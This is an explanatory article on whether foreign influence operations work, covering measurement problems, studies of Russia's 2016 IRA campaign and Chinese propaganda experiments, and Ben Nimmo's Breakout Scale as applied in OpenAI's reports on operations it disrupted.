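# Do foreign influence operations work? Success rates and how they are measured

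## What it means for an influence operation to work

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public debate or decisions that relies at least partly on hiding who is behind it. States run such operations abroad through fake social media accounts, invented news sites, front organisations and hired marketing firms. They became a wide public concern after the 2016 US presidential election, during which employees of a Russian company posed online as Americans. Platforms, governments and academics have since found hundreds of these campaigns. They are much less sure what the campaigns achieve, and they disagree partly because "success" is used to mean both that a post spread widely and that a campaign changed an election result.

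### What counts as an influence operation

The field has no settled vocabulary. Smith and Thompson (2020), in *Survey on Countering Influence Operations Highlights Steep Challenges, Great Opportunities*, asked people who study or counter these campaigns which words they used, and received 31 terms. The definition above is close to the one that Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2020) used to build a database of cases in *Trends in Online Influence Efforts*. They define a foreign influence effort as a coordinated campaign by one state to affect a specific aspect of politics in another, through media channels, with content designed to look as if it came from the target country. The content can be true, as long as its origin is disguised. The definition therefore includes a fake American persona who shares accurate news stories, but not a state broadcaster that lies under its own name. Martin and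 colleagues left out hostile stories that Russian state-funded outlets ran in 2016 about NATO's operation in Estonia, because the stories were not disguised as Estonian.

Others define influence operations more broadly. In *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?*, Yadav, Riedl and colleagues (2023) include open advertising and government information campaigns, and treat a hidden origin as one sign that an operation is unacceptable. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), tracks open and covert channels together. Official and state-controlled outlets made up 9.5% of the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most in its 2025 cases.

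Another method is to hack and leak documents, as Russian military intelligence (the GRU) did in 2016. A leak can do damage even if nobody trusts a fake persona, because the documents are real and newspapers report them. The two methods often overlap, since leakers may use fake accounts to promote the documents, and then it is hard to tell which method had the effect.

Influencers are harder to classify. A commentator who repeats a foreign government's line out of conviction, or for the advertising income, is not running an influence operation for that government. One whom the state secretly funds is, because the audience doesn't know who is behind the message. Many cases fall between these two. The Stack, reporting on a 2021 Facebook threat report, noted the growing use of "witting and unwitting proxies", and the EEAS classes 86% of the channels that recur most often in its data as aligned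 with a state but unattributed. An analyst who counts all such cases as state operations will find far more operations than one who requires evidence of a tie to the state.

Researchers return most often to the 2016 campaign of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg. According to the second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), the IRA worked at the Kremlin's direction to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton, and more broadly to set Americans against one another and against their government, above all over race. Its staff posed as Americans and produced over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. They also bought nearly 3,400 advertisements for about $100,000, far less than the operation's running costs of around $1.25 million a month.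 They persuaded some Americans to sign petitions and got help with rallies from the Trump campaign. Facebook later estimated that as many as 126 million of its users could have seen IRA content.

### From a post to a political outcome

That figure of 126 million measures an early step between a post and a political result. Different people can observe different steps.

| Link | Who can observe it | Why the next link may not follow |
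| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts published | The operators; the platform, once it has identified the accounts | Few or no real people may follow the accounts |
| Potential exposure: a post appears in the feed of accounts a person follows | The platform; researchers who know whom a person follows | The person may not log in, or may scroll past |
| Posts seen | The platform, in part; nobody outside a laboratory observes attention | Most readers do not react |
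| Engagement: likes, shares, replies | Anyone, while the post is up | People often like what they already believe |
| Changed attitudes | Researchers who question people before and after | A changed opinion may fade, or matter too little to act on |
| Changed behaviour | Researchers with turnout records or people's own accounts of their vote | Too few people may change, or in the wrong places |
| Changed political outcome | Everyone sees the result; nobody sees the result without the operation | |

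Facebook's testimony shows how hard it is to connect a post's reach to its effect. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS in October 2017, 120 pages run by Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) put posts directly into the feeds of about 29 million people between January 2015 and August 2017, and sharing helped spread the posts further. Facebook's total of 126 million people reached was an estimate from a model, and many of them may never have seen a post. Facebook's general counsel told a senator that he was not sure the company could identify the people concerned (Fortune, 2017). If it could not, researchers could not ask them how they had voted.

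Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that Twitter's larger figure of 288 million counts views over two and a half months, whereas Facebook's is an estimate of people over more than two years. One Twitter user can account for many views.

Engagement is the easiest link to measure from outside, but it isn't a necessary one, because a reader can change her mind without clicking on anything. One IRA page, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements, which shows that it found an audience but not what the audience did next. Operations can also produce a lot of material that gets little engagement. AI has made production easier, and the EEAS found AI tools in 147 of the incidents it recorded in 2025, up from 41 the year before, but much of the AI-made material was poor and drew little reaction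 from real users.

*Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026), a report for SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, covers the later links in more detail. It argues that a person who meets a message must also give it their attention, find it credible, and find it compatible with who they are. They must then believe that others think or act the same way, be able to act, and accept the consequences of doing so. The report compares relying on the usual dashboards of views and shares to judging the damage from a computer break-in by counting network packets.

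Langlois-Berthelot and Janin also argue that a message that reaches few people can matter if those people were already close to acting, such as customers about to leave a service or officials under pressure. This is plausible but unmeasured, and it could be used to excuse any operation that reached few people. It can be tested only if the analyst names the group and the behaviour in advance, which is their first recommendation.

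### Why an effect needs a counterfactual

The effect of an influence operation is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can directly observe what they would have done, known as the counterfactual. If support for a candidate rises by two points while an operation promotes her, the rise might have come from a debate, a scandal on the other side or the normal return of party loyalists before polling day.

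According to *On Disinformation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (Wanless, 2020), an assessment needs a baseline to measure against, a rationale that connects the action to a specific change, and a way to track that change in the audience. Much public evidence lacks all three. Former staff of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested Facebook users' data, insisted that their work had swayed votes in 2016 but offered no measurements. Wanless adds that platforms can also exaggerate by publishing reach and engagement figures that do not directly measure any effect on the audience.

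Knowing exactly what an operation did is not enough to show whether it worked. Investigators have documented the US government's campaign to sell the invasion of Iraq in unusual detail, including the planted news stories and the contracts with public relations firms. By April 2003, 77% of Americans supported the invasion, but Yadav and colleagues write that it is hard to say whether the war would have happened without the campaign.

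Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the operation. The best method is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who sees the message. If that isn't possible, they can track the same people over time and compare those who saw the message with those who didn't, though the two groups usually differ from the start because people choose whom they follow. Where neither method is possible, Langlois-Berthelot and Janin propose a "synthetic population", a simulated public that provides an explicit baseline. Analysts must state their assumptions to build such a model, but its results can be no more reliable than those assumptions, and Langlois-Berthelot and Janin call for testing it first on past crises.

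Their standard is too strict in one respect. They want to count only changes in behaviour, but their own examples of target behaviours include trust in a source, which researchers mostly learn about by asking people. A lasting change of attitude is a real effect, even though it comes at an earlier stage than a changed vote.

Few studies have properly compared the effects of the influence operations that governments worry about most. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarised a review of 82 studies, published between 1995 and 2020, that compared exposed with unexposed people. Of these, 74% concerned traditional mass media, and only one examined a foreign government's use of social media to sway voters in a democracy. Access to data is part of the reason. In Smith and Thompson's open survey, 59% of respondents ranked it as the first or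 second most important problem in the field.

### Reach multiplied by effect

Once there is a counterfactual, the basic sum is short:

average effect on the population = share of people reached × average effect on each person reached

In a hypothetical electorate of one million, an operation reaches 10% of voters, or 100,000 people, and 1% of those switch from candidate A to candidate B. That is 1,000 people, or 0.1% of all voters. The margin moves by twice as much, 0.2 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B. If A would have won by 500,900 votes to 499,100, B now wins by 200. If A would have won by a full point, A still wins. In the closer race, if the same 1,000 people had stayed home instead of switching, the margin would have moved by about 0.1 points and A would still have won.

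So a tiny effect can decide a very close election without being detectable in an ordinary poll. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, about thirty times the shift in this example.

Arguments based on reach alone go wrong by leaving out the second factor. If 90,000 of the 100,000 people reached already supported B, only 10,000 could switch, and at the same 1% rate the operation would gain 100 votes instead of 1,000. There is also reason to expect the effect per person to be small. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite a 2018 analysis by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which drew on 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average persuasive effect close to zero on candidate choice in US general elections. Those campaigns were open and domestic, and many knew their voters better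 than a foreign operator is likely to.

### What the operation was for

The calculation above assumes that the aim is to change votes. The aim is often something else, in which case finding no effect on votes proves little about whether the operation worked.

An operation may be meant to mobilise people who already agree, or to keep opponents at home. The test is then turnout, and the right audience changes too. Content that reaches only committed supporters will convert almost nobody but might still get them to the polls. When the IRA itself called a rally, it is unusually easy to judge what would have happened otherwise, because the rally would probably not have taken place without the IRA. It is no easier than usual to establish how the rally affected anyone's opinions.

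Measuring whether an operation has sown distrust requires repeated surveys of confidence in elections or institutions. The cause of any decline is hard to identify. Trust may fall because people read the operation's posts, or because they read in the newspaper that a foreign power was manipulating them. The latter is a second-order effect, which comes from the reaction to an operation or from belief in its power, and can occur even if the posts persuade no one.

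An operation that aims to silence critics leaves researchers even less to count. The EEAS describes Chinese efforts to induce self-censorship abroad through threats and incentives aimed at journalists, academics, businesses and members of the diaspora. If these efforts work, criticism goes unpublished, so engagement figures can't measure the effect. Researchers would have to interview the people under pressure or compare what they published before and after the pressure began.

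Finally, the people who run an operation may mainly need to please whoever pays them. Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian operative now in prison, claimed to have worked on presidential elections in nine Latin American countries, paid through a chain of intermediaries. Wanless notes that his measures of success included how fast the rumours he planted spread. A client may find such a number convincing enough to renew the contract, which is a success for the contractor whether or not the operation influenced any voters. Likewise, the IRA's monthly budget is evidence that its backers wanted the operation to continue, but only weak evidence that it was effective.

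### The base rate of success

The base rate of success is the share of all operations, detected or not, that reach a stated level of effect. It depends on what researchers count as an operation and what level of effect they count as success.

The number of influence operations depends on what is counted. Martin and colleagues counted 76 foreign efforts from 2013 through 2019 and set aside 60 other information operations that met only some of their criteria. They defined each effort by its attacker, target and political goal, so Russia's campaign to polarise American politics and its campaign against conservative critics of Trump are two entries. Each entry also needed at least three sources, which excludes operations that were undetected or too weak to attract coverage. A later version, *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (2023), extends the period to early 2021.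 Facebook counted networks of accounts instead, and had found more than 150 by May 2021, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). The EEAS counts incidents, several of which may belong to one campaign. It logged 540 in 2025 and warns that they are not a representative sample.

The other choice is which link to count as success. In a hypothetical set of 100 known operations, all publish posts, 40 draw reactions from real users, five get into the newspapers and one measurably changes how people behave. The success rate is 40%, 5% or 1%, depending on the link. If there were also 100 undetected operations and none changed behaviour, the last figure would fall to 0.5%; if ten did, it would rise to 5.5%.

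## Did people exposed to foreign propaganda change their minds?

Partly by luck, Eady and colleagues could follow the same people through the IRA's Twitter campaign and work out which of its posts could have reached each of them. They were already surveying a panel of Twitter users during the 2016 election, before the public knew the IRA's accounts were fake.

### The IRA on Twitter in 2016

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The respondents had shared their account names, so the researchers could collect 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts the respondents followed. When Twitter later published a list of IRA accounts, the researchers searched the collection for those accounts' posts. They also found retweets, which made up 75–80% of the exposure by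 election day.

The researchers then tested whether people with more IRA posts in their feeds had changed their answers more between April and the election. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of fixed traits, such as age group or upbringing. The questions covered eight issues (such as a border wall and tariffs on China), general ideology, how far apart people placed Trump and Clinton, and their vote.

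Very few people had much exposure to IRA posts. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposure, and 10% for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent had none. Eady and colleagues found no detectable link between exposure and changes in issue positions, polarisation or voting.

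A study may fail to detect an effect only because it was too small or too noisy, so the researchers added equivalence tests. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out effects larger than a stated size in either direction, here 0.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people differ on an outcome. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the limit would be five points. For 17 of the 18 attitude outcomes, the data ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

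That bound rules out large changes in attitude but not small ones. Eady and colleagues cite a field experiment in which televised issue advertisements moved attitudes by about 0.01 standard deviations. An IRA effect ten times as large would still fall within the bound.

### Could the tweets have changed the result?

Eady and colleagues' central estimate is that exposure to foreign propaganda lowered Trump's support among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. They compare the upper end of that interval with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest. His margin in Michigan was smaller, and the estimate applies only to Twitter users, not to all voters.

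About 21% of American adults used Twitter. If voters used it at the same rate, 0.78 points among users is about 0.16% of all voters (0.78 × 0.21). If all of those voters switched from Clinton to Trump, the margin moved by twice that, about 0.33 points.

| State | Trump's official margin (points) | Electoral votes | Would removing a 0.33-point shift flip it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.23 | 16 | Yes |
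| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 20 | No |
| Wisconsin | 0.77 | 10 | No |

Losing Michigan alone would not have cost Trump the election. He won states worth 306 electoral votes and needed 270, so he would still have had 290 without it. Clinton needed all three states. To account for Wisconsin's margin, the effect among Twitter users would have had to be about 1.8 points, more than double the upper end of the interval.

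This calculation assumes that the estimated relationship is causal, that it was the same in every state, and that the tweets influenced only people on Twitter. If the IRA's posts worked much better on voters in the Midwest than elsewhere, the calculation is wrong. It also leaves out Facebook and Instagram.

### How much weight the null result can bear

One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, as Joshua Tucker, who co-wrote the study, pointed out in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*. This weakens both ways of measuring exposure. About 63% of respondents had at least one IRA post in their feeds, so comparing them with those who had none puts hundreds of people in each group. But outside the most exposed tenth of the sample, the study's totals work out at an average of fewer than 20 posts per exposed person over eight months. A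 comparison by number of posts does include people with heavy exposure, but a few people received most of the posts, and the heavily exposed were mainly strong Republicans with little room to move towards Trump. Eady and colleagues accept that the relationship might have looked different if the posts had reached a different set of users.

The researchers also could not see which posts anyone read. Counting people who scrolled past the posts as exposed tends to shrink the estimated effect of reading them. Tucker reasonably responds that exposure was so lopsided that the measure probably still separates people who saw many IRA posts from people who saw none. The problem also matters less for estimating the effect on the whole election than the effect of reading a single post, because posts that nobody read did not change any votes.

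Twitter compiled the list of IRA accounts and has not published its method. Eady and colleagues reply that other researchers have used the list successfully. That gives some reassurance that the listed accounts were fake, but not that the list is complete. If the list missed any accounts, the study would have counted some exposed people as unexposed, further diluting the effect.

Exposure to the posts was also not random. Eady and colleagues respond that most people saw them through retweets, without choosing to follow a Russian account, and that the results hold under three measures of exposure. They concede that people still choose whom they follow. This kind of bias could hide a real pro-Trump effect only if something else was pushing the exposed people away from Trump during the same months. That is possible, but it seems unlikely for strong Republicans in a general election.

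Exposure outside Twitter is the hardest gap to close. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018) found IRA tweets embedded in stories from 32 of the 33 major American news outlets it searched, 116 articles in all. The exposure figures do not include the readers of those articles. Tucker cautioned that anyone who credits such a story with an effect should compare it with all the other news people saw during the campaign.

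Research on ordinary campaigning also supports the null result. Eady and colleagues cite experiments in which Facebook advertisements or campaign videos moved vote choice by about 0.7 points, an estimate not distinguishable from zero, and suggest treating this as the upper limit of the IRA's effect. They estimate that 32 million Americans, about 13% of adults, were potentially exposed on Twitter. If each had been swayed as much as the people in those experiments, about 0.09% of voters would have changed sides, shifting the margin by 0.18 points, a little less than Trump's lead in Michigan. The true limit may be higher, because an account posing as a neighbour might be more persuasive than an advertisement that names its sponsor.

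### Other evidence on the Russian campaign

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar result earlier with a different measure. The researchers followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter often, and surveyed them in October and November 2017. They counted interactions with IRA accounts, such as liking a troll's tweet or following the account. They found no measurable change in any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party and the mix of political accounts a person followed. The people most likely to interact with trolls already followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own side.

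This evidence is weaker than a sample of 1,239 suggests, because only 44 people in the main analysis interacted with an IRA account for the first time between the two surveys. The study also covers a single month a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. It adds some support to the idea that the IRA mostly reached people whose views were already fixed, but it provides almost no evidence about 2016.

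Ruck (2019), in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, appears to have found the opposite. Ruck's team used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each of several series from its own past and the past of the others. Changes in retweets of IRA posts came about a week before changes in the poll numbers of one candidate, whom Ruck identified in a later article as Trump. The pattern held after controlling for the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account. The team found no such link for Clinton's poll numbers, although many of the posts attacked her.

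The retweets could have risen before Trump's poll numbers without causing them to rise. Retweets of pro-Trump material partly reflect how excited his supporters are, and that excitement shows up on Twitter within hours, while polls take days to conduct and publish. A terrorist attack or a bad week for Clinton could raise the retweets first and the polls a week later, even if the trolls had no effect. This explanation fits the absence of any link with Clinton's numbers as well as Ruck's explanation that the trolls mobilised conservatives. Eady and colleagues' data on individuals are better suited to the question, and they show no sign that the people with the posts in their feeds were the ones who changed their minds.

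A better design would use days when the IRA posted less for reasons unrelated to American politics, such as Russian public holidays. Almond, Du and Vogel did this in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* and reported suggestive evidence that the holidays affected prices in election betting markets. This design deals with the problem in Ruck's analysis, but betting prices reflect what traders expect, which is weak evidence that anyone's vote changed.

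None of these studies bears on the argument of Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, whose 2018 book *Cyberwar* makes the best-known case that Russia helped elect Trump. Much of her case concerns the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats, which reached voters through news coverage. WikiLeaks published emails from the Democratic National Committee in July 2016. On 7 October, it began publishing emails from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, within hours of the release of the *Access Hollywood* tape, on which Trump boasted of groping women. Journalists covered both the tape and the emails. Jamieson also stresses how many voters were still undecided. By Ruck's account of her argument, 13% made their final choice in the last week.

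News coverage of the leaked emails could more plausibly have changed the result than the tweets, because it reached nearly everyone, including wavering voters who would never have seen an IRA account. Its effect is also much harder to test. Almost all voters were exposed to the coverage, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and nobody knows which stories would have run instead if the emails had stayed private. Tucker said his study has no bearing on the effect of this coverage.

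### Experiments with Chinese propaganda

Randomised experiments avoid the problem that people choose what they see. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,500 Americans to spend four minutes on it. Some feeds contained real videos by pro-China influencers, some contained videos from Chinese state media, and some contained only unrelated material. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video to the end, while the rest could scroll past videos, as on the real app.

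Having influencers in the feed raised favourability towards China by 0.21 on a four-point scale in the scrolling group, and each extra minute of watching added about 0.1. Participants also came to think better of China's economy, culture and political system. State media lowered favourability by 0.09 in the same group, although Incerti and colleagues had predicted that it would help China too. The influencer videos that raised favourability most showed things like high-speed trains, electric cars and night-time skylines. Many of the state videos that lowered it most showed marching soldiers or Chinese officials criticising the United States. The influencer and state videos differed in both messenger and message, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

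At the end, Incerti and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen killings and condemned the Chinese government. Neither kind of video changed how many signed. They also questioned people right after the videos, so nobody knows whether the warmer feelings lasted until the next day. Unlike TikTok users, participants had been warned that they might see content from the Chinese government and had agreed to take part.

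State media did much better in an earlier experiment in 19 countries, which did not include the United States. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2022) showed people videos from China's international broadcaster CGTN, from American government broadcasters, from both, or about nature. Of those who saw the Chinese videos, 54% preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 16% of those who saw only nature videos. The result sounds more modest in the version published in 2025, where the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one.

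A jump from 16% to 54% after a few short videos suggests that many people had no firm opinion beforehand. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, notes that 43% of the group that saw only nature videos believed China was a democracy. She also reports that Europeans and North Americans were far less likely than Africans and Latin Americans to favour China after watching, which may partly explain why state media failed to persuade Incerti's American participants. The TikTok clips also differed in content and came from a period of open quarrels over tariffs.

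### Why persuasive videos can have negligible effects

The experiments and the Twitter study are compatible because they measure different things. An experiment that assigns people to watch a video estimates its effect on those who watch it, while a field study estimates what happens when most people don't watch.

Egami, Green, Kim and Mattingly (2025), as described by Incerti and colleagues, found that CGTN most persuades the people least likely to choose to watch it, while those who do choose it already like China. This pattern makes the difference between the effect when everybody is made to watch and the effect when people choose for themselves especially large. Suppose 2% of a population would choose the channel, and watching would raise their support for China by one point and everyone else's by ten. An experiment that made everybody watch would correctly find an average gain of almost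 ten points, but if people chose for themselves, average support would rise by only 0.02 points because only the 2% would watch.

Incerti and colleagues let people scroll, which removes only part of this gap. Participants could skip pro-China videos, but the researchers had put many of them in the feed. On the real TikTok, such videos are rare compared with non-political content. Participants watched more of each pro-China video than of popular celebrities' clips, so boredom doesn't explain the small audience. How often TikTok's algorithm offers the videos may matter more.

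Competing messages also weaken the effect of propaganda. In the 19-country experiment, people who saw both Chinese and American videos moved towards China less than people who saw only the Chinese videos. IRA tweets competed with about 25 times as many posts from national news media.

The effect of propaganda also depends on which opinion it is meant to change. Most Americans seldom think about China's railways, so a video may give them their first information about them. But their choice between a Republican and a Democrat rests on years of party loyalty. Tucker said in early 2023 that he could probably predict how 90% of the country would vote in 2024 without knowing who the candidates were.

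Social media can influence votes, though. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. Participants who could earn $20 in fortnightly quizzes about the creators' videos watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each. Their policy views moved to the left by roughly 0.1 standard deviations, and those who followed mainly political creators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Turnout did not change. The creators were American and open about who they were, and participants had a financial incentive to watch for months. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that social media can't have larger effects than campaign advertisements. Eady and colleagues' bound of 0.2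 standard deviations also doesn't rule out an effect of this size on attitudes.

A foreign government that could win that kind of loyal following would have a better tool than the IRA's tweets, but the TikTok experiment does not show that China has one. Incerti and colleagues classified 204 accounts as pro-China influencers based on what they posted. At least three of an account's ten latest videos had to be about China and portray it favourably, and the account could not be a known state outlet. They did not establish that Beijing directed or paid any of these accounts, and they note that they could not have seen such payments. They estimate that the median account eligible for TikTok's payments earned $400 to $800 a month from views, which is enough to motivate some people to make these videos. Without evidence of hidden sponsorship, these accounts do not count as an influence operation,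 however persuasive their videos are.

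## The Breakout Scale and what it shows about known operations

Eady and colleagues published their study more than six years after the election it covered, but an investigator who finds a network of fake accounts may have only days to decide whether to warn the public. She usually doesn't know what the operators want, and she can't survey the people they are trying to reach. *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper by the investigator Ben Nimmo for the think tank Brookings, proposes ranking operations by how far their content has spread. Anyone can observe and check this as soon as a post goes up.

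In a chapter of *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, edited by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022), Nimmo explained that an operation can affect people only if its content reaches them. Failing to reach an audience is therefore a sign of failure, but reaching one does not prove success. He writes that the scale measures "potential impact" and is not designed to measure actual impact. The web page for Brookings' video *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) describes the scale more loosely, as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in behaviour.

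### The two questions and the six categories

Nimmo asks how many communities see an operation's content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people who get news from the same source, such as a Facebook group or a local newspaper. Platforms include social media sites, newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities' public statements. The examples below are Nimmo's.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
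| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 sites and forums, usually with no response from real users |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-China network, in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts |
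| 4 | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from IRA accounts |
| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | The musician Roger Waters, who repeated a false claim about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group |
| 6 | A concrete response in the real world, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government, which summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

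The size of the audience does not affect the category. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category 1 if its posts don't spread beyond those followers, because they already agree with it. Category 5 ranks above Category 4 because a candidate who repeats a claim will probably get many news outlets to cover it at once, and a pop star can bring it to people who never follow the news.

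Category 6 is the only one that refers to what people did. The 2020 version included any operation that triggers a policy response or other concrete action, and any that contains a call for violence, even if nobody acts on it. In the 2022 chapter, Nimmo required calls for violence to pose a credible risk, meaning that the operators show specific intent and an apparent ability to carry it out. Generic threats no longer qualify, but calling two hostile groups to protest at the same time and place does.

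In May 2016, two of the IRA's Facebook pages called opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, which puts its 2016 campaign in Category 6. Nimmo places an IRA operation from October 2019 in Category 2. It reached supporters of Black Lives Matter, gun rights and other causes, but only on Instagram.

The GRU's 2016 hacking operation also belongs in Category 6. Russian officers released stolen emails through DCLeaks, a website they had set up, and through WikiLeaks. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who chaired the Democratic National Committee, announced her resignation two days after WikiLeaks began publishing the committee's emails. She would hardly have resigned on the eve of her party's convention without the leak, so its effect is unusually clear in this case. Her resignation is not evidence that the leak changed any votes.

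Other Category 6 cases are harder to judge. Nimmo includes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which followed a long run of false claims about electoral fraud. Donald Trump and his allies made many of those claims openly, so this was not an influence operation in the sense used here. The scale also has no method for estimating what would have happened without an operation.

### Rating a campaign that lasts for years

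Nimmo applies the scale most readily to single moments, and treats a long campaign as a series of them. One Spamouflage video from November 2020 appeared on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only a cluster of probably automated accounts promoted it, so it was a Category 2 moment. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted another Spamouflage video to his 1.7 million followers, which made it Category 5.

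Secondary Infektion also spent nearly all its time in Category 2. Its one big jump, to Category 5, came a few weeks before Britain's 2019 general election, when Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn presented trade documents that the operation had leaked online. Labour lost badly, so an operation can reach Category 5 without visibly helping the politician who uses its material, although the operators may not have cared who won.

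Anyone who uses the scale to count successes has to choose between a campaign's peak and its usual level. Counting peaks favours long-running operations. If a campaign had a 1% chance each month of being noticed by a celebrity, it would have about a 45% chance of at least one Category 5 moment in five years, even if its operators never improved.

Nimmo uses the ratings mainly to decide what investigators should do next. They can often keep watching an operation in Category 1 or 2 until they know who is behind it. In Category 3, he suggests telling the platforms first and waiting to tell the public, because press coverage could push the operation into Category 4. Categories 5 and 6 usually call for immediate exposure.

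### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, regularly uses the scale in its reports on operations it has banned. Nimmo has worked there as an investigator since 2024. This is a conflict of interest, because low ratings make OpenAI's products look less harmful. However, the criteria are public, so outsiders can challenge a rating.

In October 2024 OpenAI put Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, in Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add content to the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2.

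"Tech and Tariffs", a cluster of accounts that probably originated in China, received the lowest rating of 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the cluster's comments and cartoons about American trade policy appeared only on X and drew little or no reaction. OpenAI did not separately rate a second Chinese cluster, which blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills.

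OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate project, in which operators in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The social media posts had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3.

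Three more ratings appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). An operation nicknamed Fish Food wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for accounts with no declared link to it. OpenAI put it at the top of Category 3. It put two others at the low end of Category 4 because they had placed articles on news sites:

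- No Bell published pro-Russian commentary on African sites, much of it under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists.
- Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI traced its users to several countries, including a hired operator in Pakistan, and did not name any government as the sponsor.

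The highest rating, Category 5, went to an operation called "Dark Clark" in OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Russian operators had set up a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They appear to have run it through an invented person called Mia Clark. Its local employees seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

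The table also includes a rating for Nine—emdash Line, a small network that attacked pro-democracy figures in Hong Kong and critics of China in the Philippines. The rating comes from a summary of OpenAI's October 2025 report by Anvilogic, a security company.

| Date of rating | Operation | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Stop News | 2 (previously 3) |
| October 2025 | Nine—emdash Line | 2 |
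| February 2026 | Fish Food | 3, top end |
| February 2026 | No Bell | 4, low end |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | 4, low end |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | 3, low end |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | 5 |

Three of these eight operations reached Category 4 or higher. The October 2026 report also covered an Iranian operation that, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. If mainstream outlets ran those articles, it would reach at least Category 4 by the same reasoning, and the share would be four of nine. Both figures cover only operations OpenAI detected and described, so they may differ a great deal from the success rate of all influence operations.

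They also depend on whether an analyst rates each operation by its peak or its usual level. Trolling Stone got only some of its material onto regional news sites, so an analyst who rated its typical post would place it lower and count two of eight. No Bell would probably keep its rating, because it routinely placed articles.

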